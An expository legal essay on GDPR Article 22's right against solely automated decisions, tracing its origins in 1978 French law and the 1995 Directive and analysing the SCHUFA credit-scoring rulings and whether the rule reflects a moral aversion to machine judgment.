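# Legal rights against solely automated decisions and the moral aversion behind them

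## What the right says and the terms it uses

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The usual example is an online loan application. A program combines the applicant's answers with a credit agency's data, calculates a score, compares it with a threshold and sends a refusal within seconds, without any bank employee reading the application. Article 22 forbids the bank to decide this way unless one of three exceptions applies.

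The score is a forecast about the applicant based on other people's conduct. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, explains that the agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group did. The German court that first heard the dispute found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

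The GDPR calls the applicant the data subject, the person whose data the bank processes and about whom it decides. It calls the bank the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for the processing. Scoring is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness.

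### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, begins with a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated ...". The right applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it either changes the person's legal position or affects her about as seriously. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit changes a legal position. On the prevailing view in Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a bank that declines to sign a loan contract does not change the applicant's legal position, so her case depends on the words "similarly significantly affects".

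"Solely" is the word that matters most in practice. A decision is solely automated if no human meaningfully influenced it before it took effect. If a bank clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal without opening the file, this is a rubber-stamp review, and the decision is still solely automated. To take the refusal outside Article 22, the bank needs meaningful human involvement, which means that someone with the authority, competence and information to change the result must consider the case before the refusal goes out.

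The Court of Justice of the EU reads paragraph 1 as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the bank whether or not the applicant complains.

Paragraph 2 takes much of this back. A controller may leave the decision to the machine in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
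- the person has given explicit consent.

A bank would naturally rely on the contract exception, since the applicant is asking for a contract. It is harder to say how strictly the word "necessary" should be interpreted.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention comes after the automated decision. If a bank automatically refuses a loan, for example, the applicant can ask for a person at the bank to reconsider. That person must look at the merits but may refuse the loan again, as Thomas Helbing notes. Where the exception comes from a national law, that law must provide the safeguards, which under the SCHUFA ruling must include the same three rights.

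Paragraph 4 concerns sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health or sexual orientation. Even when an exception applies, a controller may not base a solely automated decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

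### Recital 71

EU laws open with recitals, which are numbered statements of the reasons for the rules. Recitals create no obligations, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 71 accompanies Article 22 and gives the two standard examples of the decisions it covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

The recital also goes further than the article. Unlike paragraph 3, it lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, and it adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

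The second half of the recital is about making the machine's results more reliable. Controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects. The first half objects to the absence of a human, and much of the disagreement about the purpose of Article 22 is over which half matters more.

### Who enforces the right

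National supervisory authorities enforce the GDPR. They are independent public bodies that take complaints, investigate controllers, and can order them to change what they do or fine them. Rijo links an 825 million euro fine against Uber, the ride-hailing company, to automated decisions under Article 22. Ireland has the Data Protection Commission, while in Germany the federal states have their own authorities. The authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidelines on how to interpret the law.

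The SCHUFA case, which reached the EU's highest court, began when a woman whom the judgment calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the supervisory authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then challenged the rejection before the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

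That court could not settle the case without knowing whether a credit score can itself be a "decision" under Article 22. A national court that faces a question of EU law like this one can pause its proceedings and refer the question to the Court of Justice. The national court judges whether it needs the answer. The Court of Justice presumes that the question is relevant and declines only in narrow circumstances, such as when the problem is hypothetical. Governments may submit their views, as Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Finland did here. An Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises the judges, may also deliver an opinion before the Court rules.

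On 7 December 2023, more than five years after the original complaint, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court interprets the law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides who wins. Courts in the other member states must also follow the interpretation, so a case about one refused loan in Germany can change what Article 22 means throughout the EU.

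### A text under negotiation

The wording of Article 22 may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission has proposed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right in paragraph 1 with a provision that sets out when solely automated decisions are permitted. It would also let a bank use the contract exception even where an employee could have made the decision.

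Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. Some national governments seem to have had doubts about the change as well. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the European digital rights network EDRi, found no Article 22 change in an early compromise draft by the Council, where those governments sit. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The existing text applies until the institutions agree.

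The dispute is partly about tone, which is relevant here. A right "not to be subject" to a machine's decision sounds like a protest against being judged by machines, while a list of conditions sounds like ordinary regulation of a risky product.

### Moral aversion and three other complaints

Suppose the applicant says that a computer should never have decided on her loan. She could mean several things, and we can tell which by asking what would satisfy her.

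A loan applicant refused by a bank's program may think that her score is wrong. Good evidence that the program predicts repayment better than the bank's staff ought to answer that complaint, at least as far as it concerns the method. She may suspect that the program puts people of her ethnic origin at a disadvantage, and then a thorough audit that finds no such effect is the right reply. Or she may want to know why the bank refused her, which a clear account of the factors and their weight would tell her. None of these complaints is about machines as such, since human loan officers also make mistakes, discriminate and keep their reasons to themselves. A bank could in principle meet all three without bringing in a person.

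If she still objects after the bank has met them, her objection is a moral aversion to machine decisions, which is the judgment that a machine should not decide certain matters about people, however accurate it is. Someone can hold this view about loans, jobs or prison sentences and still be content for a program to sort her email. Moral aversion differs from unease because it is a judgment about what ought to happen. A person may feel uneasy about a new technology without thinking its use wrong, or use the online form because it is quick and still think that the bank should not work this way.

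Some complaints are hard to classify as either concern about error or moral aversion. The applicant may want a human because a human would listen to her unusual circumstances. Her concern is error if she expects a fairer result from being heard, but it is much closer to moral aversion if she thinks the bank owes her a hearing whatever the result. Demands for accountability are also hard to classify. Rijo writes that Article 22 exists "to keep a human answerable for outcomes that change lives". But a bank's directors can answer for a program's refusals without anyone reading the applications, so a demand for accountability does not by itself require a human to decide.

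### Does the law express the aversion?

Article 22 is one version of a right to a human decision, the general idea that a person may insist on being judged by a human. In an opinion on consumer credit, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021) recommended that consumers be able to obtain a human assessment whenever a credit check involves profiling, even if the check is not solely automated. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and several countries outside the EU have their own rules. Such laws may express a moral aversion to machine decisions, or something that looks like it, such as caution about error and bias.

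Readers of Article 22 disagree about its purpose. The law firm Bird & Bird, in its guide to the GDPR, reads Recital 71 as making clear that the objectionable element is the lack of human intervention. The Court of Justice of the EU explains the article's purpose by the risks of automated processing, citing the dangers of discrimination and error from the same recital. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) identifies Recital 4's principle that data processing "should be designed to serve mankind" as one of the law's founding rationales. But that principle covers every use of personal data, including the file a human loan officer consults, so it is weak evidence of an objection to machines deciding.

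Thomas Helbing traces Article 22 to human dignity and the idea that a person should not become the mere object of a machine's evaluation. But he does not think that every automated decision violates dignity, because EU law allows no exceptions to human dignity and Article 22 has three. He concludes that in practice the article mainly guards against incorrect or discriminatory results. Transparency cannot be its whole purpose, because other articles of the GDPR already secure it.

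This argument succeeds against an absolute aversion but not against a milder one. Someone might think it wrong for a machine to judge people without their permission. The consent exception fits that view, but the contract exception fits it poorly, because a loan applicant asked for a loan and never agreed to let a program decide.

On its face, Article 22 applies however accurate the machine is. It contains no accuracy threshold, so a bank can't gain an exemption by proving that its program makes fewer mistakes than its staff. This is better evidence for the aversion reading, but it isn't decisive, because lawmakers often use blanket rules against risks that are hard to assess case by case. A speed limit, for example, applies even to the best driver on the road, and nobody thinks it expresses a moral objection to speed. The reasons lawmakers gave when they wrote Article 22 are therefore stronger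 evidence than the lack of an accuracy threshold.

If Article 22 codifies the aversion, whether it applies should also depend on who makes the decision. The text partly fits this, because the same score and the same refusal fall outside Article 22 once a competent person has really considered the file. Yet lawmakers who cared only about accuracy might have written the same rule if they trusted people to catch a machine's mistakes. Thomas Helbing's commentary reads the prohibition as covering only adverse decisions, so a program that grants a loan in full does not infringe it. That reading fits a fear of harm better than an aversion to being judged by a machine, which would remain even when the loan is granted. Paragraph 1 does not mention adverse decisions, however, so Helbing's reading is open to argument.

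The claim that Article 22 codifies a moral aversion also depends on why people support the rule. A survey in which most respondents ask for a human decision-maker is weak evidence, because people who fear mistakes would give the same answer as people who object on principle. Researchers can separate the two by asking again after telling participants that the machine is at least as accurate as the person, treats groups equally and explains its results. If most participants then accept the machine, they wanted a better decision. If most still insist on a human for loans and jobs, but not for trivial matters, the claim becomes much easier to defend.

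## What lawmakers feared when they wrote the rule

### The French law of 1978

The rule in Article 22 goes back to a French scandal over government files. By 1974 the French state was secretly compiling a register to identify individuals, called SAFARI. That March, the newspaper *Le Monde* ran a headline that linked the name to a hunt for the French. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the government then renamed the register and set up a commission that, unlike earlier groups of experts, worked in public. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) grouped its findings under headings about few present infringements of liberty and about risks for the future. The law that followed in January 1978 was therefore more a precaution than a response to proven harm.

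Section 2 of that law, which *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) gives in translation, restricted decisions that involve an appraisal of human conduct. Courts could not base such decisions on automatic processing that describes the person's profile or personality, and government bodies and private parties could not base them *solely* on such processing. Section 3 let people learn and dispute the data and the logic behind results used against them.

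The ban that applied to courts did not include the word "solely", so a French judge who studied a computer profile carefully and then relied on it would still have broken the law. The ban kept such profiles out of judgments about conduct, however accurate they were, which went further than Article 22 does. Its purpose therefore can't have been to keep a human in charge, because a judge already was.

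The fears on record are more practical and concern error and state power. A French Senate document warned that officials who relied on computing alone could form a stereotyped image of a person that didn't match who he really was. It also warned that computers could become a leading weapon of a police state, and complained that the government's main aim was less to protect liberties than to give automated processing an institutional footing.

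France has kept a stricter rule for courts than for other decision-makers. In 2018 its lawmakers adopted Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104*, which again barred courts from basing an appraisal of behaviour on automated personality assessments. It barred other decision-makers only from using them as the sole basis.

### From judging conduct to causing harm

Bygrave finds the French rule in only two other national laws from before 1995, those of Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992). The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, included a version in its September 1990 proposal for a data protection directive and rewrote it in October 1992. The rule became Article 15 of the final Directive of October 1995. The GDPR, a regulation adopted in 2016, later replaced the Directive.

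| Text | Which decisions | Machine's role | Kind of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 1978, courts | Those that appraise human conduct | Any basis | Describes a profile or personality |
| France 1978, others | Those that appraise human conduct | Sole basis | Describes a profile or personality |
| 1990 proposal | Those that assess the person's conduct | Sole basis | Defines a profile or personality |
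| 1992 proposal | Those that adversely affect the person | Sole basis | Defines a personality profile |
| Article 15, 1995 | Those with legal or significant effects | Sole basis | Evaluates personal aspects, such as creditworthiness |
| Article 22, 2016 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole basis | Any automated processing, including profiling |

In 1978 and 1990 the rule depended on whether a decision involved assessing someone's conduct, even if the consequences were minor. From 1992 onwards it depended on how the decision affected the person. Lawmakers with a moral aversion to machine decisions would more naturally choose the older wording, because it identifies something a machine should not judge. Lawmakers who wanted to contain a risk would start from the damage, as the later versions do.

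The change was gradual, though. The 1992 and 1995 texts still required some evaluation of the person. The Commission explained in 1992 that the rule would not cover a cash machine that refuses money to a customer over her credit limit, because the machine draws up no personality profile.

### The Commission's two reasons

The Commission explained the rule twice and gave a different reason each time. Bygrave quotes both.

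In 1990 the Commission wrote that the provision protected the data subject's interest "in participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". Powerful institutions held extensive profiles of people, and if they based decisions solely on a person's "data shadow", the image of him in their records, he would lose the ability to influence those decisions.

Suppose a loan applicant missed several payments because she was in hospital. A bank employee who speaks to her can take this into account, but a program that reads only her payment history can't. Her complaint is that she had no say in the decision, and she could make the same complaint about a clerk who decided from a paper file without contacting her. On the Commission's reasoning, a program that asked about her circumstances and weighed her answer would restore some of her influence. The lending software of 1990 couldn't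 weigh an unscripted explanation, so in practice a right to take part was a right to deal with a person. The need for a person came from this limit of the software, and the Commission did not present it as a moral principle.

This reason is best described as a concern for participation. It comes closer to moral aversion only if the bank owes the applicant a hearing regardless of the result and only a human can give her one, and the Commission claimed neither of these things.

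In 1992, the Commission justified the rule by warning that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. This is a prediction about behavior that researchers can test, and they now call the tendency automation bias. The word "abdicate" also assumes that the responsibility belonged to a human in the first place, a moral premise the Commission did not argue for.

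It is somewhat odd to use this prediction to justify a rule against solely automated decisions, because if no human takes part, nobody is there to defer to the machine. The Commission dealt with this by not counting a person who simply applies the computer's result as a safeguard. Its example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of her results in a computerised psychological test. Even though the employer is human, the rejection would go against the principle, because "human judgement must have its place".

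If people trust machines too much, requiring a person to take part in the decision may not help, because that person may also trust the machine too much.

The Commission's 1992 remarks on lending are the best evidence that it did not object to machine judgment as such. It accepted that a lender could approve loans solely on an automatic risk score. The lender had to protect the applicant only if the score was negative, for example by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Someone with a moral aversion to machine judgment would have asked for a human in both cases. Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that Article 15 covered decisions with purely beneficial effects, even though the drafters had removed the word "adversely" from the text after these remarks, a change that might suggest a wider aim.

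It is less certain that the governments and members of parliament who adopted the Directive shared these reasons. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (1995), a summary of the procedure, records that the Council agreed with the approach of the 1992 proposal. The Council was agreeing with a long text as a whole, so this doesn't prove that every government had the same fear about one article.

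### Judgment by machine as an insult

Bygrave also reads into the Commission's words a concern that a person's data shadow, though thin and often misleading, could replace the actual person as the authority on who she is. He connects this with alienation and a threat to human dignity.

Article 15 applied to decisions that "significantly" affect a person. Bygrave argues that the insult to her dignity from "the simple fact of being judged by a machine" might alone count as such an effect in certain circumstances, such as when she had no reason to expect an automated judgment or when nothing reasonably justified it. A considerable number of other people would also have to regard her feelings as reasonable.

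One of Bygrave's examples shows that this aversion is moral. An employer chooses a new employee solely on the basis of a psychometric test. She gets the job, so she has no adverse result to complain of, but she may still find it demeaning that a test decided, and a better test would not remove that objection.

The Directive gave her no protection. Article 15 allowed a solely automated decision in the course of entering into a contract if it granted the person's request, and she had asked for the job and got it. Bygrave criticises this exception because it rests on the assumption that people who get what they asked for have nothing to object to. The criticism is fair, but the exception also weakens the case that the drafters had dignity in mind, because they gave up the protection where dignity would be the main thing left to protect.

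Bygrave makes the claim more strongly in a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*. He writes that each generation of the rule rests "first and foremost" on fear for human dignity in the face of machine determinism, and that worries about error and discrimination add to this fear. He may be right about the wider culture of data protection law, but the ranking is his own, since neither of the Commission's two explanations mentions dignity.

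He also argues that Article 22 is not aimed at machine decisions as such, because it covers only those with serious effects. The rule could still reflect a moral aversion, since such an aversion need not extend to trivial decisions.

### Why Europe and the United States diverged

In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) traces the rule to the different histories of European and American data protection law. In Jones's account, European lawmakers came to see automated processing as a threat to the data subject's dignity and responded with a right to human involvement, while American policy was more inclined to welcome full automation because computers seemed fair and objective.

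Jones describes objectivity as the attraction of computers in the United States. The Commission's 1992 explanation treated this objectivity as a danger, because officials would stop thinking for themselves. The difference also showed in the "safe harbor" agreement that the EU and the United States concluded in 2000 on transfers of personal data to American companies. Bygrave points out that the agreement left out the principle of Article 15, even though a working party of European data protection authorities had wanted it included.

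If a shared European concern for dignity had produced the rule, however, more countries should have had one before the Directive required it. Germany, whose constitution begins with human dignity, is not among the early adopters that Bygrave lists. Jones's cultural history explains why the idea met little resistance in Europe more convincingly than it explains why France adopted it in 1978, when SAFARI and the fear of a police state were much more immediate concerns.

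In an earlier article, Jones criticizes laws that focus on automation itself. Jones argues that people and machines depend on each other in practice and that humans will always be somewhere in the loop, so lawmakers should give guidance on how to design and use automated systems responsibly. The Commission's worry about deferential officials fits this argument, because it concerns how people and machines work together.

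### Huq's objection to the history

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds little evidence of the concerns behind Article 15 and concludes that its history "yields scant guidance" on how to justify such a right. He cites Bygrave's statement that automation could diminish "the role played by persons in shaping important decision-making processes" and calls it a tautology. Machine decisions necessarily reduce the role of persons, but that doesn't explain why human decisions are better.

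The objection depends on cutting the quotation short. In Bygrave's 2000 text, the sentence continues "that affect them", so the persons in question are those the decision is about, not the officials who make it. The Commission's wording is clearer still, since it names the data subject's interest in participating. The claim that a loan applicant loses influence when a bank decides from her records alone is not a tautology, because it could be false if the bank's employees never listened to applicants.

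Huq's claim about missing evidence is also too strong. The Commission published two explanations, and his criticism does not address the second, which is about officials who defer to computers. The Directive's preparatory papers, as listed by CIPIL, a law centre at the University of Cambridge, also run to more than 800 pages by early 1994, including notes from national delegations and comments from a banking federation. But Bygrave says these papers do little to clarify the conditions for applying Article 15, so they are as little help in working out the scope of the right as Huq suggests.

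Part of his objection still holds after the correction. The Commission assumed that people have more influence over a human decision-maker than over a machine, but it never explained why this must be true. Its argument about participation supports a right to be heard, but it supports a right to a human decision-maker only if we also assume that hearing someone requires a human.

### Why Article 15 was hardly ever applied

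Article 15 was law for more than twenty years and had very little effect. FIDIS, a European research network on identity and profiling, found no case law on it. Huq mentions one German decision, which held that credit scoring fell outside the article. According to Bygrave's later chapter, Germany's Federal Court of Justice issued that decision in January 2014, almost ten years before the Court of Justice of the EU took the opposite view in its own SCHUFA ruling.

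Bygrave had predicted much of this in 2000. The right applied only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it was based solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated personal aspects of the individual. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, since it was lost if any one condition failed. Fully automated decisions of this kind were also still far from widespread, and there was little official guidance on what the conditions meant.

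The form of the law also made cases less likely. A directive requires member states to pass their own legislation. Belgium wrote an outright prohibition with exceptions, but on Bygrave's reading a state could instead leave it to each person to object, and an applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her is unlikely to do so. Even if she objected successfully, in Bygrave's view the controller had to review critically the criteria behind the decision but did not have to change them. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that Europeans did not mind machine decisions.

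### What the GDPR changed

Unlike the Directive, the GDPR applies directly in every member state. It also widened the rule. On the reading Bygrave now prefers, a decision no longer has to involve a profile of the person. In 2000 he was unsure whether Article 15 covered a computer's refusal of a retirement pension based only on income and assets, because such figures reveal little about a person's character. Under Article 22, it would no longer matter whether those figures amount to a profile.

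The GDPR also strengthened the safeguards. The Directive mentioned "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view" only as an example of a suitable measure. The GDPR adds the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and Bygrave regards the right to demand a proper human review as Article 22's most valuable achievement. In *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) judge the protection stronger on its face than that of Article 15 of the Directive, although they have doubts about it.

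The GDPR is more permissive than the earlier law in that it allows an exception where the person consents. The European Parliament had asked for this exception in 1992, but the Commission refused, arguing that a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms and that the job-seeker's consent would not protect her enough.

The stated reasons also changed. Recital 71 emphasizes error and discrimination. Neither of the Commission's earlier explanations mentions discrimination, and their only hint of error is the reference to officials giving a result "too much weight". According to Bygrave, machine learning was not prominent in the GDPR negotiations. Lawmakers kept a rule that the Commission had defended as a protection for participation and human responsibility, and they added reasons about the quality of the decision.

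## What counts as a decision, and whether the rule is a ban

The GDPR took the word "decision" from the 1995 Directive without defining it. The lack of a definition hardly matters when a bank's own program refuses a loan, but when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan, each can say that the other decided. The Court of Justice dealt with that situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling.

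### Who refused the loan?

In July 2018 OQ asked the German lender TeamBank for a 5,000 euro loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank turned her down, although SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her. The score came from a model made for this one loan product. The model drew on TeamBank's own experience of defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

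SCHUFA's defence that its customers made the decisions had some merit. The company lends no money and has no contract with the people it scores, and each lender can choose its own cutoff. If a bank lowers its cutoff, some people will get loans that it would have refused them the day before, without any change in their scores or any involvement by SCHUFA.

The Wiesbaden court saw that the defence would leave people with a right to information that nobody could fulfil. A person subject to a solely automated decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank decides, SCHUFA doesn't owe her this information, and the bank can't supply it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA reached the score. The Court of Justice agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and warned that a narrow reading of "decision" would make Article 22 easy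 to circumvent.

This argument is incomplete as an account of what counts as a decision. It shows that somebody should have to explain the score, but lawmakers could achieve that by requiring the bank to get an explanation from SCHUFA. The Court therefore also needed support in the text of the law.

### The Court's three conditions

The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, because Article 22 is not limited to acts with legal effects and, under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure".

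The Court spent one paragraph on whether the decision was solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the German court had already described the calculation as automated in its question. The Court did not ask whether anyone at the bank had read the application. If the score itself is the decision, any relevant human involvement would have to be at SCHUFA, where a computer produces the scores. A loan officer's careful review at the bank matters only because it may weaken the score's influence on the outcome.

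The third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, concerned that influence. The Court of Justice accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases", and held that such a score has at least a significant effect on the person.

Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that whether a credit score is a decision now depends on what the agency's customer does with it. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. But a credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. That would be easier to apply, although it would also cover scores that don't affect anyone.

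The judgment mentions SCHUFA's claim to trade secrecy only in recounting the dispute, although Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, writes that the Court rejected it. The Court took up the question of trade secrecy later, in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court's test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court refers to a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. The language of the case was German, and German courts use *maßgeblich*, which can mean anything from "to a significant degree" to "decisively".

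Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 300 of them score below the bank's cutoff. The bank refuses 294 of them, or 98%. This is "almost all", so the scores are decisions. The bank also refuses 70 of the 700 people above the cutoff, or 10%, for reasons such as low income. If the low scorers were otherwise like everyone else, the bank would have refused about 30 of them anyway, and the other 264 refusals come from the score.

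The table varies the number of low scorers whom the bank refuses and keeps everything else the same.

| Low scorers refused, out of 300 | Refusal rate | Refusals due to the score | Share of refusals due to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 | 98% | 264 | 90% |
| 240 | 80% | 210 | 88% |
| 150 | 50% | 120 | 80% |
| 60 | 20% | 30 | 50% |
| 30 | 10% | 0 | 0% |

At 150 refusals, the bank lends to half of the people with low scores, so it would be odd to say that the score determines its practice. Yet four in five of the people it refuses would have got the loan with a better score. The real share is probably lower, because people with low scores are also more likely to have low incomes or other debts, but the pattern would be similar. A score can come to have much less influence on a bank's overall practice and still be the reason for most individual refusals.

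The Court never said whether it meant the score's influence on a general practice or on the particular decision. Its phrase "almost all cases" describes a practice, but Article 22 protects a particular person against a particular decision. The Court also gave no percentage and did not say who has to prove the score's influence.

The Court's wording also isn't limited to refusals. A bank that lends to nearly everyone above the cutoff draws strongly on the score to "establish" those contracts too. This is hard to reconcile with Thomas Helbing's view that the prohibition covers only adverse decisions, though the case before the Court involved only a refusal.

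### How German courts applied the test

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split that soon developed between German courts of first instance, which mostly sided with consumers, and appeal courts, which did not.

The Regional Court in Leipzig went furthest, holding in May 2024 that an abstract risk of a determining influence was enough. In the example, all 1,000 applicants could therefore rely on Article 22, including those who got their loans. In April 2025 the court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's scores determine lenders' decisions, because the company is central to the credit market and lenders pay for the scores. SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption, and the court awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations.

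Appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich demanded specific proof that the score had determined the refusal in question. They noted that German law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. The Munich court added in July 2025 (OLG München, 2025) that Article 22 protects people against being subjected to an automated decision with serious effects, not against the mere creation of a probability value. The courts' demand for proof is hard for applicants to meet because the evidence is usually in the bank's files, which they can't see.

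OQ's own case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which decided it in late 2025. TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many. PPC Land reports that the court still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient. It reasoned that a lender that uses a special model because the standard one predicts too poorly will give its results substantial weight. The court inferred the score's influence from the model's purpose and did not require the score to be the only factor. SCHUFA had to give OQ a better explanation, and the state's data protection authority had to make it do so. The authority could choose the means, according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce that reproduced the court's press release.

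Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed the question of proof on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case of a man for whom SCHUFA had reported different chances of meeting his obligations to the same bank, ranging from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation of the difference. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more and had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had affected him. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back. It held that calculating a score is already a decision, but that the effect is significant only if a third party relies on the score decisively when it concludes, performs or ends a contract.

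The court then made this much easier to prove. The applicant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an adverse contract decision followed at around the same time. Courts then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The court based the presumption on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice, and it expressly rejected the stricter standards of six appeal courts. It was also not persuaded by the argument that banks must assess creditworthiness themselves, since a legal duty to do so doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

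In the example, the presumption now applies at first to every low scorer the bank refuses, whether it refuses 294 or 60. That includes the 30 or so it would have refused anyway, until SCHUFA produces evidence about them. The ruling settles who has to prove the score's influence, but not how much influence is enough.

In her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Beata Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest of the ruling. She argues that people can demand a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat, so a right that should let them question the system in advance only helps them limit the damage afterwards. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a position similar to the German court's. It set aside a lower court's ruling and required that the score govern a specific further decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

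These rulings count against the view that Article 22 codifies a moral aversion to machine decisions. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to judge her creditworthiness has grounds to object as soon as it does so, but under the German and Austrian rulings she has a legal claim only once somebody has acted on the result.

### Which effects are serious enough

The words "similarly significantly affects" are much more flexible than the test of whether a person's legal position has changed. The Court of Justice said that SCHUFA's score affected OQ "at the very least" significantly, so it did not have to decide whether the effect was also legal.

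In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that the lender Svea Ekonomi fell within Article 22 because it automatically excluded loan applicants using an age limit. Mike uses the case to show that the effect on the person counts, however basic the program. The Ombudsman objected that age does not show whether someone is able or willing to pay, an objection that a better criterion would answer.

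SCHUFA's "base score" falls outside Article 22 if, as SCHUFA says, the company calculates it only for the person's own information and never sends it to anyone. The Federal Court of Justice held that, in that case, the score has no significant effect. The man in the Dresden case, whose base score was 20.22%, may find the figure insulting, but this would not bring it under Article 22. Bygrave had argued that under the old Directive the indignity of being judged by a machine might sometimes count as a significant effect, but the German court looked only at contracts.

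Many cases fall between these two. Mike distinguishes a "transactional non-selection", which is not significant enough, from a "positional assessment", which is. If a ride-hailing app offers a trip to another driver because he is closer, the first driver loses one fare and may get the next trip. If the app instead marks her as unreliable and ranks her lower from then on, it changes her standing in the system and so her future access to work.

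Small effects can also add up. If the lower ranking means she gets five fewer trips a day, at ten euros each, she loses 1,000 euros over twenty working days, even though no single missed trip matters much. Mike argues that courts should look at the combined effect, because a company could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting one serious decision into many minor ones. His argument is persuasive when the steps belong to one system that the company controls. It is harder to apply when several unrelated companies each harm someone slightly, because no single company has made a significant decision.

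Mike also describes the case law as consistent across member states. That is hard to accept, because German courts disagreed over SCHUFA for more than two years, giving opposite answers to the same question.

An aversion to machine judgment could explain why a lasting mark against someone seems worse than a lost fare, since the mark is a judgment of her. But Mike thinks it is worse because it determines her future opportunities, which is a concern about consequences.

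### A ban or an option

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and the applicant never complains. If Article 22(1) is a ban, the bank has broken the law unless an exception applies. If it is a right the applicant has to invoke, the bank has not broken the law.

Before the SCHUFA ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the rule was a ban. Mike lists Brkan, Mendoza and Bygrave as reading it as a ban, along with the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB. Tosoni and, separately, Thouvenin and colleagues held that it was a right the person must invoke.

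The wording of Article 22 supports reading it as a right that people can choose to use, rather than a ban. It gives the person a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, and the right to object in Article 21 plainly depends on the person using it. Making the protection optional would also accommodate applicants who prefer a quick automated answer.

The exceptions support reading the rule as a ban. One of them is explicit consent, which a bank would have little reason to ask for if an applicant's silence were enough. Mike also makes the practical argument that a right to object would mostly help people who know that a program is deciding about them and know how to object, and that those who most need protection are the least likely to know either.

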